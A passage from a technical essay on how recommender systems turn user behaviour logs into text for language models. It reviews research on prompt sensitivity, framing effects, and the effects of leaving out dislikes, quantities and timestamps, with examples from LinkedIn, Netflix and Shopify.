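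Engineers can test whether a choice of description affects users by writing the same logs in two defensible ways, running the rest of the system on both, and counting how many people get different results. They should compare individuals as well as averages, because an average can hide one person's loss behind another's gain. For a model trained on varied phrasing, choosing between "Thumb Down" and "disliked" will probably make little difference. Marking unclicked news as negative may well make a significant one. The effect of other choices depends on the data. For example, *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (2026) omits timestamps from users' review histories because the order already shows which reviews are recent. This may not matter for someone who reviews a book every month, but it could matter a good deal for someone returning after five years.

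Many choices about how to describe behaviour will probably not matter. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the median loss from assuming the wrong options was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot usually did the same thing anyway. Whether a choice matters can also change over time. Once models can infer autoplay from the episode times, including the word "autoplay" in the text may no longer affect recommendations. Or another team might start using the same text to build simulated users, and a phrase that was harmless in a film recommender would then affect decisions about something else.

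Crossing the threshold doesn't settle which description is right, or mean that the choice deserves much thought. Replacing one thriller with a similar one treats the user differently, but the stakes are low, as with Rudner's belt buckles. They are higher, and closer to those in his drug example, when a verbalizer helps decide who hears about a job. For choices of that kind, engineers would do well to follow Rudner's advice to scientists and be precise about which value judgements they have made and which they might have made. They could do this in a few lines of the verbalizer's documentation, listing the alternatives they considered, who would have been better or worse off under each, and why they chose as they did.

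## Does wording still change what capable models conclude?

Listing the alternatives is useful only if the choice between them can change what a model concludes. A selection rule clearly can, because it removes events. It is less obvious that a capable model will reach different conclusions from the same events in different words. *Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's output when someone rewords or reformats the input without changing the task, and researchers disagree about how much of it remains in capable models.

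Wording used to change models' answers a great deal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of the prompts for 53 tasks, such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label, and whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. For each task they measured the gap in accuracy between the best format and the worst. With only ten random formats per task, the median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. The gap remained with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often did little for another. If models were still this sensitive, a verbalizer's punctuation could affect their conclusions more than its choice of events.

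### Changed answers or changed scores

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring. Some automatic methods check the reply for an exact pattern, and others compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. Both can mark a model wrong when it knows the answer but would express it differently. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both in the usual way and with a language model as judge. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, using the judge reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across templates from 0.28 to 0.005 for Gemma-2, a small open model. Sclar and colleagues also scored by comparing option probabilities, so some of the gaps they found may have the same cause.

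People then graded a sample of the answers, which covered one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. So for about a quarter of the questions overall, changing the template changed whether the model answered correctly.

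Both findings can be true. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing the usual result for a question, about 73% of questions would keep the same result across all 12 templates, and changes in opposite directions would largely cancel out in the average. A stable average is enough for comparing models, but a viewer gets recommendations from one description of her history, and it doesn't help her that a different template would have helped somebody else.

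Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured these changes question by question. They altered benchmark questions by adding typos, stray punctuation or irrelevant personas, or by having a language model paraphrase them. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, D the question, and P the version of the prompt. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

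Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much results differ between versions of the same question. Suppose a model sees three questions in four versions each, and gets the first right every time, the second twice and the third never. The averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance gives a first part of 0.167. Only the second question's results vary between versions, with a variance of 0.25. Averaged over the three questions, this gives a second part of 0.25 / 3 = 0.083, a third of the total.

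A model that ignored the wording and answered the second question at random could produce the same figures. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the second part of their variance includes any randomness in the model's sampling, and they treat it as an upper bound. That part was roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

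They also report that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That sounds alarming, but two models with nearly equal scores can swap places easily. Typos and stray quotation marks also did much of the damage, and a verbalizer has little reason to produce either. Paraphrases are more relevant here, and they did much less harm to most models. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks:

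| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 0.88 |

GPT-5 is the exception. Romanou and colleagues limited its reasoning to save computation, so it might have done better with more. But reasoning may not make models much more robust. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, its average loss from typos and similar damage fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

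OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, and tests of newer ones mostly show less sensitivity. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two logically equivalent versions and measured how often they got both right. For GPT-5.5, this score was only 0.76% below its accuracy on the original version, and the gap was larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant difference between three prompts for any of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The prompts changed only the instructions around each question. The strongest models were also right 97 to 99% of the time, which left little room for a prompt to matter.

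A similar ceiling makes the largest recent test harder to interpret. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored one model's answers to 132,000 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. They found that scores varied less between versions of a prompt on tasks with higher average scores. But scores that average close to 100 can't vary much, and some of the rewritten prompts added irrelevant facts or vague words such as "roughly", which can change the task.

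When every version of a question has the same correct answer, an engineer using a strong model can probably stop worrying about most paraphrases. This supports the view that wording has little effect on what good models conclude, at least in these cases.

### One event, two attitudes

Descriptions of behaviour are harder to test in this way. Romanou and colleagues count a rewrite as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and nothing necessary is missing. For Ana's documentary, a verbalizer could write "watched six minutes" or "abandoned after six minutes", and both fit a log entry of a six-minute play. But "watched" suggests some interest, and "abandoned" suggests she had seen enough. Nobody can look up the expected answer, because the log does not record what she thought of the film.

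Some systems go further and state the user's attitude explicitly in the text. *More Than a Score* (2026), which trains recommenders on written feedback, includes a comparison that rewrites each interaction record as either "I like it" or "I do not like it".

A *framing effect* occurs when the wording of logically equivalent descriptions pushes judgements in a particular direction. In the best-known example, people tend to choose a safe option when they read about gains, and to gamble when they read about the same outcomes as losses. *More or Less Wrong* (2025), which studies framing in simple numerical comparisons, distinguishes framing effects from general prompt sensitivity, where answers vary without favouring one side.

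The distinction matters because averaging removes only the second kind. Suppose a model reads five neutral paraphrases of Ana's history and estimates a 38% to 42% chance that she will choose another documentary. Averaging the estimates gives a steady 40%. If the word "abandoned" lowers each estimate by 15 points, the average will be 25%. Using the same word for every viewer doesn't help, because a recommender compares titles for one viewer at a time. The word would still push documentaries below thrillers for anyone who had briefly tried a documentary.

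Language models show framing effects, sometimes very large ones. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose the second option in 4.3% of answers under one framing and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one, although the size of the effect varied between model families. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and found that a model could be accurate on each phrasing and still give different answers to the same case. However, many of its phrasings imply what the questioner believes, so a model may be agreeing with the questioner, which it could not do with a viewing history because there is no questioner.

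More information seems to reduce the effect of wording, but not reliably. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read up to four cards about the options before choosing, and compared them with 198 students. In most of the models, the gap between gain and loss wording was smaller with the cards, but it rarely fell below the researchers' threshold for practical importance. In two models, the gap was larger when they could read more cards. A loaded word may therefore matter less in a long viewing history than in a short one, but the surrounding facts won't reliably cancel its effect.

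A model that responds to "abandoned" may not be making a mistake. A friend who used that word about Ana would probably know that she hadn't enjoyed the film, so lowering the estimate is a sensible response to ordinary English. The error is in the verbalizer, which used the word without evidence that she disliked the film. Better models are less sensitive to paraphrases of a counting problem, but they won't necessarily be less sensitive to words like "abandoned", because they may pick up more of what such words imply.

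*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives some support to this. It tested how well models followed users' preferences when these were expressed in four ways, from a direct statement to a remark about a past experience. All the models did worse when the preference was only implied, but the decline was sharper for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. This may be because the other models made little use of the preferences however they were expressed. An implied preference is also weaker evidence than a stated one, so part of the decline may be reasonable.

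### Untrained models reading about people

The largest direct comparison of prompts for recommendation comes from Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*. They compared 23 kinds of prompt on 12 language models, none of which they had trained for the task, using histories from 1,600 people in eight datasets of purchases, news, recipes and local businesses. Each model ranked ten items, one of which the person had really chosen next. The score, nDCG@3, is NDCG again but counts only the top three places. These are some of the results for cheaper models:

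| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.432 |
| Restate the task first | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.445 |
| Alternate between observing and reasoning | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.369 |
| Pretend to be the user | 0.408 | 0.447 | 0.411 |

The third prompt was the best for two of the models and the worst for the other, partly because of the kind of failure that Hua and colleagues describe. Under that prompt, GPT-4o mini ranked three or fewer items in more than a fifth of cases, and the researchers filled in the rest of the ranking at random.

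The prompt's wording affected stronger models less. In a smaller test with 160 people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with the plain request and between 0.609 and 0.628 with the three more elaborate prompts. It was the most accurate model in the comparison, and newer models may well vary even less with wording.

The prompt that told the model to pretend to be the user comes closest to describing the same behaviour differently. It presented the history as that person's record, which is also how engineers set up a simulated user. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 0.05 with this prompt, while Llama 3.3's did not fall. The prompt also moved the history to another part of the input, but GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.452 with a different prompt that made the same move without the role-play, so the role probably caused most of the loss.

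Kusano and colleagues mostly changed the request and kept the history in one format, which listed each item's title, category, description, rating and review. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether "watched" and "abandoned" would lead to different rankings.

*Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested how the format of a record affects models' decisions in a related field, lending. It presented loan applicants' records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several text formats and asked models to approve or reject the loans. The best format depended on the dataset and the model. On the Ghanaian data, for example, Gemma 2 9B did best with one format and Llama 3 70B with another. In the default format, none of the language models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method that takes the fields as structured input.

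Simulated people can also change with the form of their description. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models answer questionnaires as characters of moderate or high intensity, and described each character with a rating scale, in ordinary text or in a paraphrase of the text. The average scores were:

| Description | Moderate | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 15.1 | 30.1 | 15.0 |
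| Text | 21.1 | 28.2 | 7.1 |
| Paraphrased text | 19.3 | 28.6 | 9.3 |

The two characters seem twice as far apart with the rating scale as with the text. A scale and a paragraph may differ slightly in meaning, so comparing the text with its paraphrase is fairer. Those scores differ by 1.8 and 0.4, which is small beside the gap between the characters. But if engineers used such characters to test a product, switching from scales to sentences could change the results even if the characters stood for the same people.

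### Models trained on one wording

Fine-tuning lets a model learn from outcomes what each phrase predicts, but the model can also come to depend on the exact phrases it has seen. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to pick the next film, game or musician from 20 candidates. On all three datasets, a model trained with one template did best when tested with that template.

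To remedy this, they replaced the words of the instruction with learned vectors. This alone raised the share of correct picks for films only from 44.6%, with the best handwritten instruction, to 45.0%, and the gains for games and musicians were equally small. Most of the improvement came from adding a vector that represented the individual user, which raised the figure for films to 49.5%. Once a model has trained with a good instruction, refining that instruction further seems to help little.

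Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) ran the closest test to a verbalizer in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend ten films from a person's history. They trained one version on 37 wordings of the request, including a few with spelling mistakes, and four layouts of the history, such as a numbered list or titles separated by arrows. They then tested it with five variants of the request. The share of lists containing the next film the person had rated highly differed by only 0.26 points between the best and worst variants, compared with 2.18 points for a model without the varied training. The team behind LinkedIn's 360Brew varied its templates in the hope of reducing sensitivity to wording in the same way.

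Rewording the request hardly moved the hit rate, but it changed the lists themselves more. Goksu and colleagues measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of films on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of ten that share eight films score 8/12, or 0.67, and two that share nine score 9/11, or 0.82. The average was 0.68 without varied training and 0.75 with it, so even with varied training, rewording replaced more than one film in ten on average. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a video game recommender that reasons in text. Shuffling the order of people's histories left its average accuracy close to the original, but made its results much more variable than those of older models based on item numbers.

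Even changing how titles begin in the training data can affect a system's recommendations. When Goksu and colleagues trained on titles in the form "Matrix, The (1999)", 12.47% of the recommendation lists contained the right film, compared with 10.67% for "The Matrix (1999)". The system writes its recommendations token by token, and in the second form more than 18% of the titles in the catalogue start with the same token, which may make the right title harder to reach. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

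In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), training models on more templates raised their scores and made them less sensitive to wording, but later additions raised scores by less than earlier ones. Two models agreed on the best single template for only about 30% of the datasets, so a team that selects one wording may have to repeat the work when it changes its model.

### The missing experiment

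None of these experiments with recommenders changes the attitude that a description suggests while keeping the event fixed. That experiment would be fairly easy to run. A streaming service could take 1,000 viewers who had each played a documentary for less than ten minutes, and ask them the next day whether they would like to see another. It would then write each history in three versions, which differ only in that event:

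```
Played for 6 minutes
Watched 6 minutes
Abandoned after 6 minutes
```

The experiment also needs a control for ordinary rewording. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) tests whether mentioning a user's gender or age changes recommendations, and compares that change with the effect of three paraphrases that reword only the instruction. Here, the researchers would likewise paraphrase only the request around each history. They would also run every prompt several times to distinguish the effects of wording from random sampling.

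For each viewer, the model estimates the probability p of choosing another documentary. The framing effect is the average over viewers of

p("watched") − p("abandoned").

If this difference had a standard deviation of 15 points across viewers, the average for 1,000 viewers would have a standard error of about half a point, so the test could detect a small effect. The researchers should also count how many viewers get a different first recommendation, and repeat the test with histories of 5 and 100 events.

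A model that has not been fine-tuned can be tested with the three versions alone. For fine-tuned models, the fair test is to train one copy on histories that say "watched" and another on histories that say "abandoned", then test each on the wording it was trained on. If training corrects for the attitude each word implies, the two copies should agree about as closely as two copies trained on the same wording from different random starting points. Testing each copy on the other's wording would instead show the effect of editing the verbalizer after training. A third pair of copies, trained on a mixture of both words, would show whether varied templates protect against that effect.

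Based on the evidence so far, wording will probably have a clear effect on untrained models and a much smaller one on copies that have learned what the word they were given predicts. The viewers' answers would also show which word leads untrained models to better estimates. But neither verb will fit every viewer, since some will have stopped because they were bored and others because the phone rang.

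## What is lost when refusals, quantities and timing are left out?

A verbalizer that omits Ana's six-minute play doesn't have to choose between "watched" and "abandoned". Many verbalizers leave out what people turned down, how much of something they did, or when they did it. In some experiments, these omissions improved predictions. A text can't contain more information than the log it came from, so the improvement may be better evidence about the model than about the omitted events.

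### Posts that members scrolled past

LinkedIn's feed provides the most direct test of leaving out refusals. Before the ranker runs, a *retriever* narrows hundreds of millions of posts to the one or two thousand that the ranker can score. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a retriever for posts from outside a member's network, built on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model reads one text about the member, with her profile and past posts, and another about each candidate post. It turns each text into a single vector by averaging the vectors it computes for the text's tokens. The system then retrieves the posts whose vectors are most similar to the member's.

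The team compared two kinds of history. One included posts that the member had seen without responding, and the other included only posts that she had paused on, liked, commented on or shared. Recall@10 is the share of the ranker's top posts for a member that also appear in the retriever's top ten:

| Training loss | All posts | Only posts with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.307 | 0.394 |
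| InfoNCE | 0.398 | 0.424 |

All later versions left the ignored posts out. In a live test against LinkedIn's older retrieval system, the finished retriever increased the daily number of members who interacted with the feed by 0.2%. The test did not compare it with a version that kept the ignored posts.

When the team removed the ignored posts from the history, it filled the freed space with more posts that the member had responded to. The table therefore shows that these posts were more useful per token than the ignored ones, but it doesn't show that ignored posts are useless. A third version, with the ignored posts removed and the space left empty, would have isolated their effect. A score below the full history's would have meant that the ignored posts were useful, though less so than their replacements, and a score above it would have meant that they made the model's predictions worse.

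Ignored posts lowered recall by 0.087 under one training loss and by only 0.026 under the other, although the histories were the same. This suggests that confusion played some part, since much of the drop must have come from how the model learned to use those histories. The model is also small by current standards, at 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of refusals.

Recall is also limited as a measure because it treats the production ranker's ordering as the right answer. Suppose the ranker's top ten for a member includes three posts about cryptocurrency, a subject she has scrolled past for months. A retriever that had learned to avoid the subject could match at most seven of the ten, for a recall of 0.7, while one that copied the ranker's mistake could score 1. Recall is useful to engineers who need the retriever to supply what the ranker will pick, but it doesn't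 measure whether members saw fewer posts they didn't want.

LinkedIn did not discard the ignored posts entirely, since they still had a role in training. For a member and a post she responded to, the InfoNCE loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the member and that post, each sⱼ⁻ is her similarity to some other post, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls when the post she responded to scores above the others. Most of the others come from different members' histories, but adding two posts that she had seen and ignored raised recall by 3.6%. So the ignored posts did contain useful information.

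As with GenRec's reward weights, though, using refusals in training can't replace putting them in the text. If two nurses' logs are turned into the same text but only one nurse has scrolled past posts about agency work, training on those refusals lowers the score of such posts for both.

### When dislikes help

Ouyang, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* that refusals can improve a language model's recommendations if the text marks them as refusals. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to pick from 20 candidates the next film or book that a person would rate highly. They wrote each history with and without the items the person had disliked, and with and without ratings. A line with a rating looked like "Toy Story | Rating: 4".

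Including disliked items made the predictions worse when the items had no ratings, but improved them on both films and books when ratings were added. This is probably because an unrated list of everything someone has watched is the same whether she loved the first half and hated the second or the other way round. If the disliked films are left out, a trained model can at least infer that she liked everything on the list. Once each item has a rating, the model can distinguish what she liked from what she disliked and learn from both.

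LinkedIn may still have been right to drop ignored posts, because scrolling past a post often isn't a deliberate opinion in the way a one-star rating is. In *CoNRec*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for the shopping service Taobao, where a missing click usually means indifference and the "not interested" button means dislike. When they tried to predict what a user would reject next, adding the user's clicks and purchases to the record of past rejections unexpectedly lowered the share of correct predictions by 45%. They think the clicks and purchases, which were several times as numerous as the rejections, drew the model's attention away from them. Their histories use semantic IDs instead of sentences, so the problem isn't specific to text.

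Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model in stages. It first sees only the last three days of rejections, then all of them, and finally the positive events as well. This suggests a different reading of the LinkedIn result. When a model performs badly on a mix of two kinds of evidence, it may be worth changing the training order or labelling the evidence more clearly before removing one kind.

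It is also hard to measure how well a model predicts refusals. Only 7% of users' next rejections on Taobao fell in the category they rejected most. Chen and colleagues explain that the service stops showing things a user has rejected, so she can't reject them again. Her next rejection depends heavily on what the service displays. When they counted all rejections over the following week, the share of users' top four disliked categories that appeared among them rose from 17% to 48%. An engineer who tested a verbalizer's dislikes only against the next recorded dislike could easily conclude that they were useless.

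### Numbers in a prompt

Even a number included in the text can have almost no effect on the model. This happened with popularity in LinkedIn's retriever. Hertel and colleagues found with the feed ranker that a member's own history can't supply this information. The retriever's text included raw counts of views and likes, some in the tens of thousands. But in a test on a smaller dataset, Ramanujam and colleagues found a correlation of −0.004 between a post's popularity and its similarity to the member. The retriever was effectively not using popularity, which is an important signal for the ranker.

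The way a tokenizer splits numbers may be part of the cause. Llama 3's tokenizer groups up to three digits at a time from the left, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45", and 1234 becomes "123" and "4". Both counts begin with the same token although one is about ten times as large, so the model has to work out the size from the tokens that follow. VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* reports that LinkedIn's model treated "views:12345" like any other text.

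Ramanujam and colleagues added engagement rates, as percentages from 1 to 100, beside the raw counts. Each percentage fits into one token. At the same time, they cut every post to its first 60 tokens. The correlation rose to 0.116, and recall rose from 0.158 to 0.184.

The team made both changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Shortening the posts could have raised the correlation even without the percentages, because the model averages over tokens. A two-token popularity count would make up 2 of 302 tokens in a post with 300 tokens of text, but 2 of 62 if the text were cut to 60, about five times the share. Shortening the posts also lets more of them fit in a member's history, which could have improved recall. Two more training runs, each with only one of the changes, would have separated their effects.

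LinkedIn eventually wrote counts as percentiles inside special tokens. A post at the 90th percentile has more views than 90% of posts. This loses the exact count, so posts with 12,300 and 12,900 views may be written identically. That difference probably matters much less than the one between 1,234 and 12,345, which the model had failed to capture before.

A separate LinkedIn team tested the form of numbers more carefully. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, describe small language models that rank search results, and report how AUC changed as the team altered the prompt step by step:

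| Change to the prompt | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Descriptive names for the numbers in place of short codes | +5.8% |
| "True" and "False" for yes-or-no values | +1.7% |
| A click rate added | +5.1% |
| Numbers cut to two decimal places | 0.0% |

The first two changes add no information about the member or the result, but they still helped. They did so even though the team trains its ranking models on members' actions, which should let a model learn what a code stands for. This suggests that wording can still matter after training, at least for models this small. The click rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times a result was displayed, so a model with both counts could in principle have calculated it.

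Numbers can greatly improve predictions when they are written carefully into these prompts. Adding measures such as the number of shared connections raised AUC from 0.831 to 0.908 for predicting who would send someone an invitation to connect. The team behind LinkedIn's abandoned text ranker had found the strength of a connection hard to express in a prompt, which may have been partly because of how they wrote it.

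Some quantities describe how much a person cares about something. Ouyang and colleagues used hours played as a substitute for ratings on the game store Steam. They put the hours into the training objective, which asks the model to prefer a chosen game to a rejected one by at least a margin:

margin = λ × (s₁ / √t₁) / (s₂ / √t₂).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of preference for the chosen and rejected games, t₁ and t₂ are their distances in time from the decision, and λ sets the overall size of the margin. A game that a player went on to play a lot gets a larger margin than one they hardly touched. Without this term, the model picked the right game in 35.9% of cases. Adding strength of preference raised the figure to 42.0%, and adding time raised it to 46.7%, but both additions require information that a log recording only "played" would not contain.

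### Yesterday or in March

People's aims change, and a list of their actions may not show when. *PAIR* (2026), which describes how LinkedIn recommends people to its paying members, notes that someone looking for a job this week may be networking more casually next month. The system models a member's current aim from the profiles she clicked most recently, in order. Suppose two members clicked the same five recruiters in the same order, one yesterday and the other in March, and neither has clicked on anyone since. Unless something else in the input gives the dates, the model receives the same history for both. The clicks also leave out the profiles each member saw but didn't open, and how long she spent on the ones she did.

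Adding the dates seems an obvious remedy, but Du, Udagawa and Tateno (2025), in *Not Just What, But When*, found that it can make matters worse. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to pick a person's next purchase from 20 candidates. These are the results for video games:

| Information about time | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Timestamps as text | 54.2% |
| Gaps between purchases in days, as text | 56.3% |
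| Gaps as text and as learned vectors | 56.8% |
| The same, with the gaps also weighting the items | 61.7% |

Timestamps contain all the information in the gaps, since each gap can be calculated by subtracting one date from the next. The lower score must therefore come from how the model used the timestamps. Llama 2 was released in 2023, and current models are much better at arithmetic, so they might benefit from timestamps even though Llama 2 did not.

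In the last version, a trained component uses each gap to set the weight of the purchases up to that point. This produced most of the improvement. But Du and colleagues did not test a similar component without the gaps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training the component gives the model in comparing purchases.

The averages also don't show how results differed between shoppers. For people with the longest gaps between purchases, writing the gaps as text raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.3%. For those with the shortest gaps, it lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 60.6%. That makes sense, since the gap before a purchase is more informative for someone who returns after two years than for someone who buys a game every week. With the full system, accuracy rose to 59.1% for the first group and 65.6% for the second.

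Language models may make little use of the order of interactions, even though most verbalizers keep it. *Enhancing Temporal Sensitivity of Large Language Model for Recommendation with Counterfactual Tuning* (2025) cites an experiment in which disturbing the order of people's histories reduced the accuracy of language-model recommenders only slightly, compared with the drop for older sequence models.

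Telling a model to pay attention to time does not necessarily help. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 3.1 model text histories from Netflix with timestamps and watch durations, and asked whether a viewer would play anything from a row of titles. The current time and other facts about the session were among the most useful information in the prompt. But when the prompt also told the untrained model to weigh recent events more heavily and look for daily and seasonal habits, the model scored 29% lower than it did with a plain question. It predicted "play" 34 times as often as "skip", although the two were equally common.

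The Netflix histories stopped at 50 events because adding more no longer helped. Ziabari and colleagues plan to summarise older viewing in text profiles instead, which would let the model draw on a much longer period. Such a profile would have to distinguish old tastes from new ones, so the prompt in *KVUse* would be unsuitable because it forbids any mention of time.

### Two profiles of the same person

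One way to keep this distinction is to write two profiles. In *Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation*, Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write one profile of recent interests and one of lasting interests from each person's history. One viewer "recently favors heartwarming classics and romantic films" but has long preferred intense dramas and film noir. The system turns each profile into a vector, combines the two with learned weights, and predicts how likely the person is to choose each item.

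The tests used Amazon data on about 10,000 people who had bought or reviewed films and television, and a similar number for video games. The film histories averaged about twelve items and the game histories fewer than five. The table gives Recall@10, here the share of people's later choices that appeared in the top ten:

| Description of the person | Films and television | Video games |
|---|---|---|
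| Average of all items, as vectors | 0.0113 | 0.0645 |
| Recent and older items averaged separately, as vectors | 0.0118 | 0.0693 |
| Short-term and long-term text profiles | 0.0132 | 0.0665 |

The text profiles did best for films. For games, the vectors that separated recent from older items did better in the top ten, although the text profiles found slightly more of the right games in the top twenty (0.1021 against 0.0982). Sabouri and colleagues suspect that separating the periods gains little for people with few purchases because their tastes are more stable. A simpler explanation is that half of the game players had three items or fewer, so their recent and lasting profiles have to describe much the same purchases. A language model asked for both kinds of interests may describe a difference that the purchases don't show.

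On films, the researchers also tried one general profile in place of the pair covering two periods. It scored 0.0178 in Recall@20, compared with 0.0223 for the pair and 0.0199 for a simple average of all items. Merging the two periods into one description substantially lowered the score, but the pair also contains more text, and either profile alone scored only about 0.019. Two general profiles, written separately, would have controlled better for length.

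Even a pair of profiles loses most of the timing. "Recently" refers to the end of the history, which could be last Tuesday or three years ago. The profiles also won't show that somebody watches romantic films every December and at no other time, unless the model that writes them detects the pattern and includes it.

### Nine actions in a shop

A verbalizer can keep every event and still lose distinctions through the names it gives them. *SimTrace* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system from Shopify and Columbia University, converts real shoppers' clicks into simplified records. A language model then follows these records in a copy of the shop to produce artificial browsing sessions, which other researchers can use to train simulated users without seeing private logs.

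The records allow nine actions. Five concern shopping: search, detail, add, remove and checkout. The others are goto, back, stay and terminate. "Detail" covers both opening a product page and choosing an attribute such as a size. "Goto" covers following a link, applying a filter and changing the sort order. "Stay" covers anything that happens without leaving the page, such as scrolling. The system also replaces each product with a code, a category and a price range.

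Suppose one shopper sorts shoes by price, with the cheapest first, and another filters for shoes made without leather. Both then open a pair in the same price range. Their actions become

```
goto (sort by price)       ->  goto
goto (filter: no leather)  ->  goto
detail (shoes, mid-price)  ->  detail
```

so each session reads "goto, detail". The clearest evidence of what each shopper cared about has disappeared. SimTrace does add a description of the shopper, with ratings for traits such as price sensitivity and concern for ethical sourcing, which may restore some of it. But that description is an inference about the person, and anyone who later works from the records can't check it against the filter she chose.

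Lu and colleagues have good reasons for a short list. Different logging tools record different things, some down to individual mouse movements, and a common vocabulary makes their logs comparable. It also helps protect privacy, partly by leaving out detail.

The simplified records seem to keep enough detail for some purposes. A model trained on the artificial sessions predicted whether real sessions would end in a purchase about as well as a model trained on real ones. Their F1 scores, which balance missed purchases against false alarms, were 65.5 and 64.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a purchase is a broad outcome. A shop that wanted to know why people change the sort order would need to distinguish events that the nine labels merge.

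The language model that follows the records also has to fill in what they omit. If a record shows only that someone searched for a phrase, the model must find the search box, type the words and submit them, which are easy steps to guess. If the record is labelled "goto", the model has to choose among filters, menus and sort orders, and its guess may look like the user's behaviour.

### Reasons for leaving something out

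Engineers may omit an event because it is noise, because it takes up too many tokens, or because the model uses it badly. LinkedIn has had all three reasons for dropping ignored posts. LinkedIn's 360Brew team considered most impressions uninformative. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* reports that limiting the retriever's histories to posts with a positive response cut memory per training sequence by 37% and made each round of training 2.6 times as fast. Ramanujam and colleagues' retriever also did better without the ignored posts.

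Leaving out the posts a member ignored loses nothing about the member only if those posts are noise. The savings in memory don't show that they are, because the savings would have been just as large if the posts had been highly informative. GenRec's rule against very short plays is likewise a tradeoff between their value and the number of tokens they use. A drop in recall when the ignored posts are included shows that one model couldn't use them well. Engineers can reconsider these omissions when computation gets cheaper or they adopt a better model, provided they remember the reasons for them.

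Whether something is noise also depends on what someone wants to learn from the log. Scrolling may be noise to someone predicting purchases, but a designer who wants to know whether shoppers reach the size chart at the bottom of the page needs scrolling data more than almost any other record.

Even for a single target, showing that a field is informative is much easier than showing that it is noise. If any model predicts new cases better with the field than without it, the field contains information that the rest of that model's input didn't supply. If a model does no better, the field may be noise, or the model may be unable to use it. Du and colleagues report results for two older recommenders that read item numbers and differ mainly in whether they also receive the gaps between purchases. With the gaps, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.9% for games, from 50.9% to 54.1% for CDs, and from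 38.0% to 58.6% for books. Some of that information may overlap with what a language model learns from titles, since Llama reached 60.2% on books without any dates. But an engineer who had tried timestamps only as text, and seen accuracy on games fall, could easily have mistaken them for noise.

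## Is predictive accuracy a neutral judge of a description?

A drop in accuracy can mislead engineers about a field, as it might have with the timestamps. But they need some way to choose between descriptions, and accuracy seems fair because they can calculate it from the log and it doesn't depend on whether somebody on the team likes a phrase. LinkedIn's summaries of job-seekers are a good test of that fairness, because Arora and colleagues trained a verbalizer mainly on how well a model could predict from its texts, and they report what the verbalizer learned to write.

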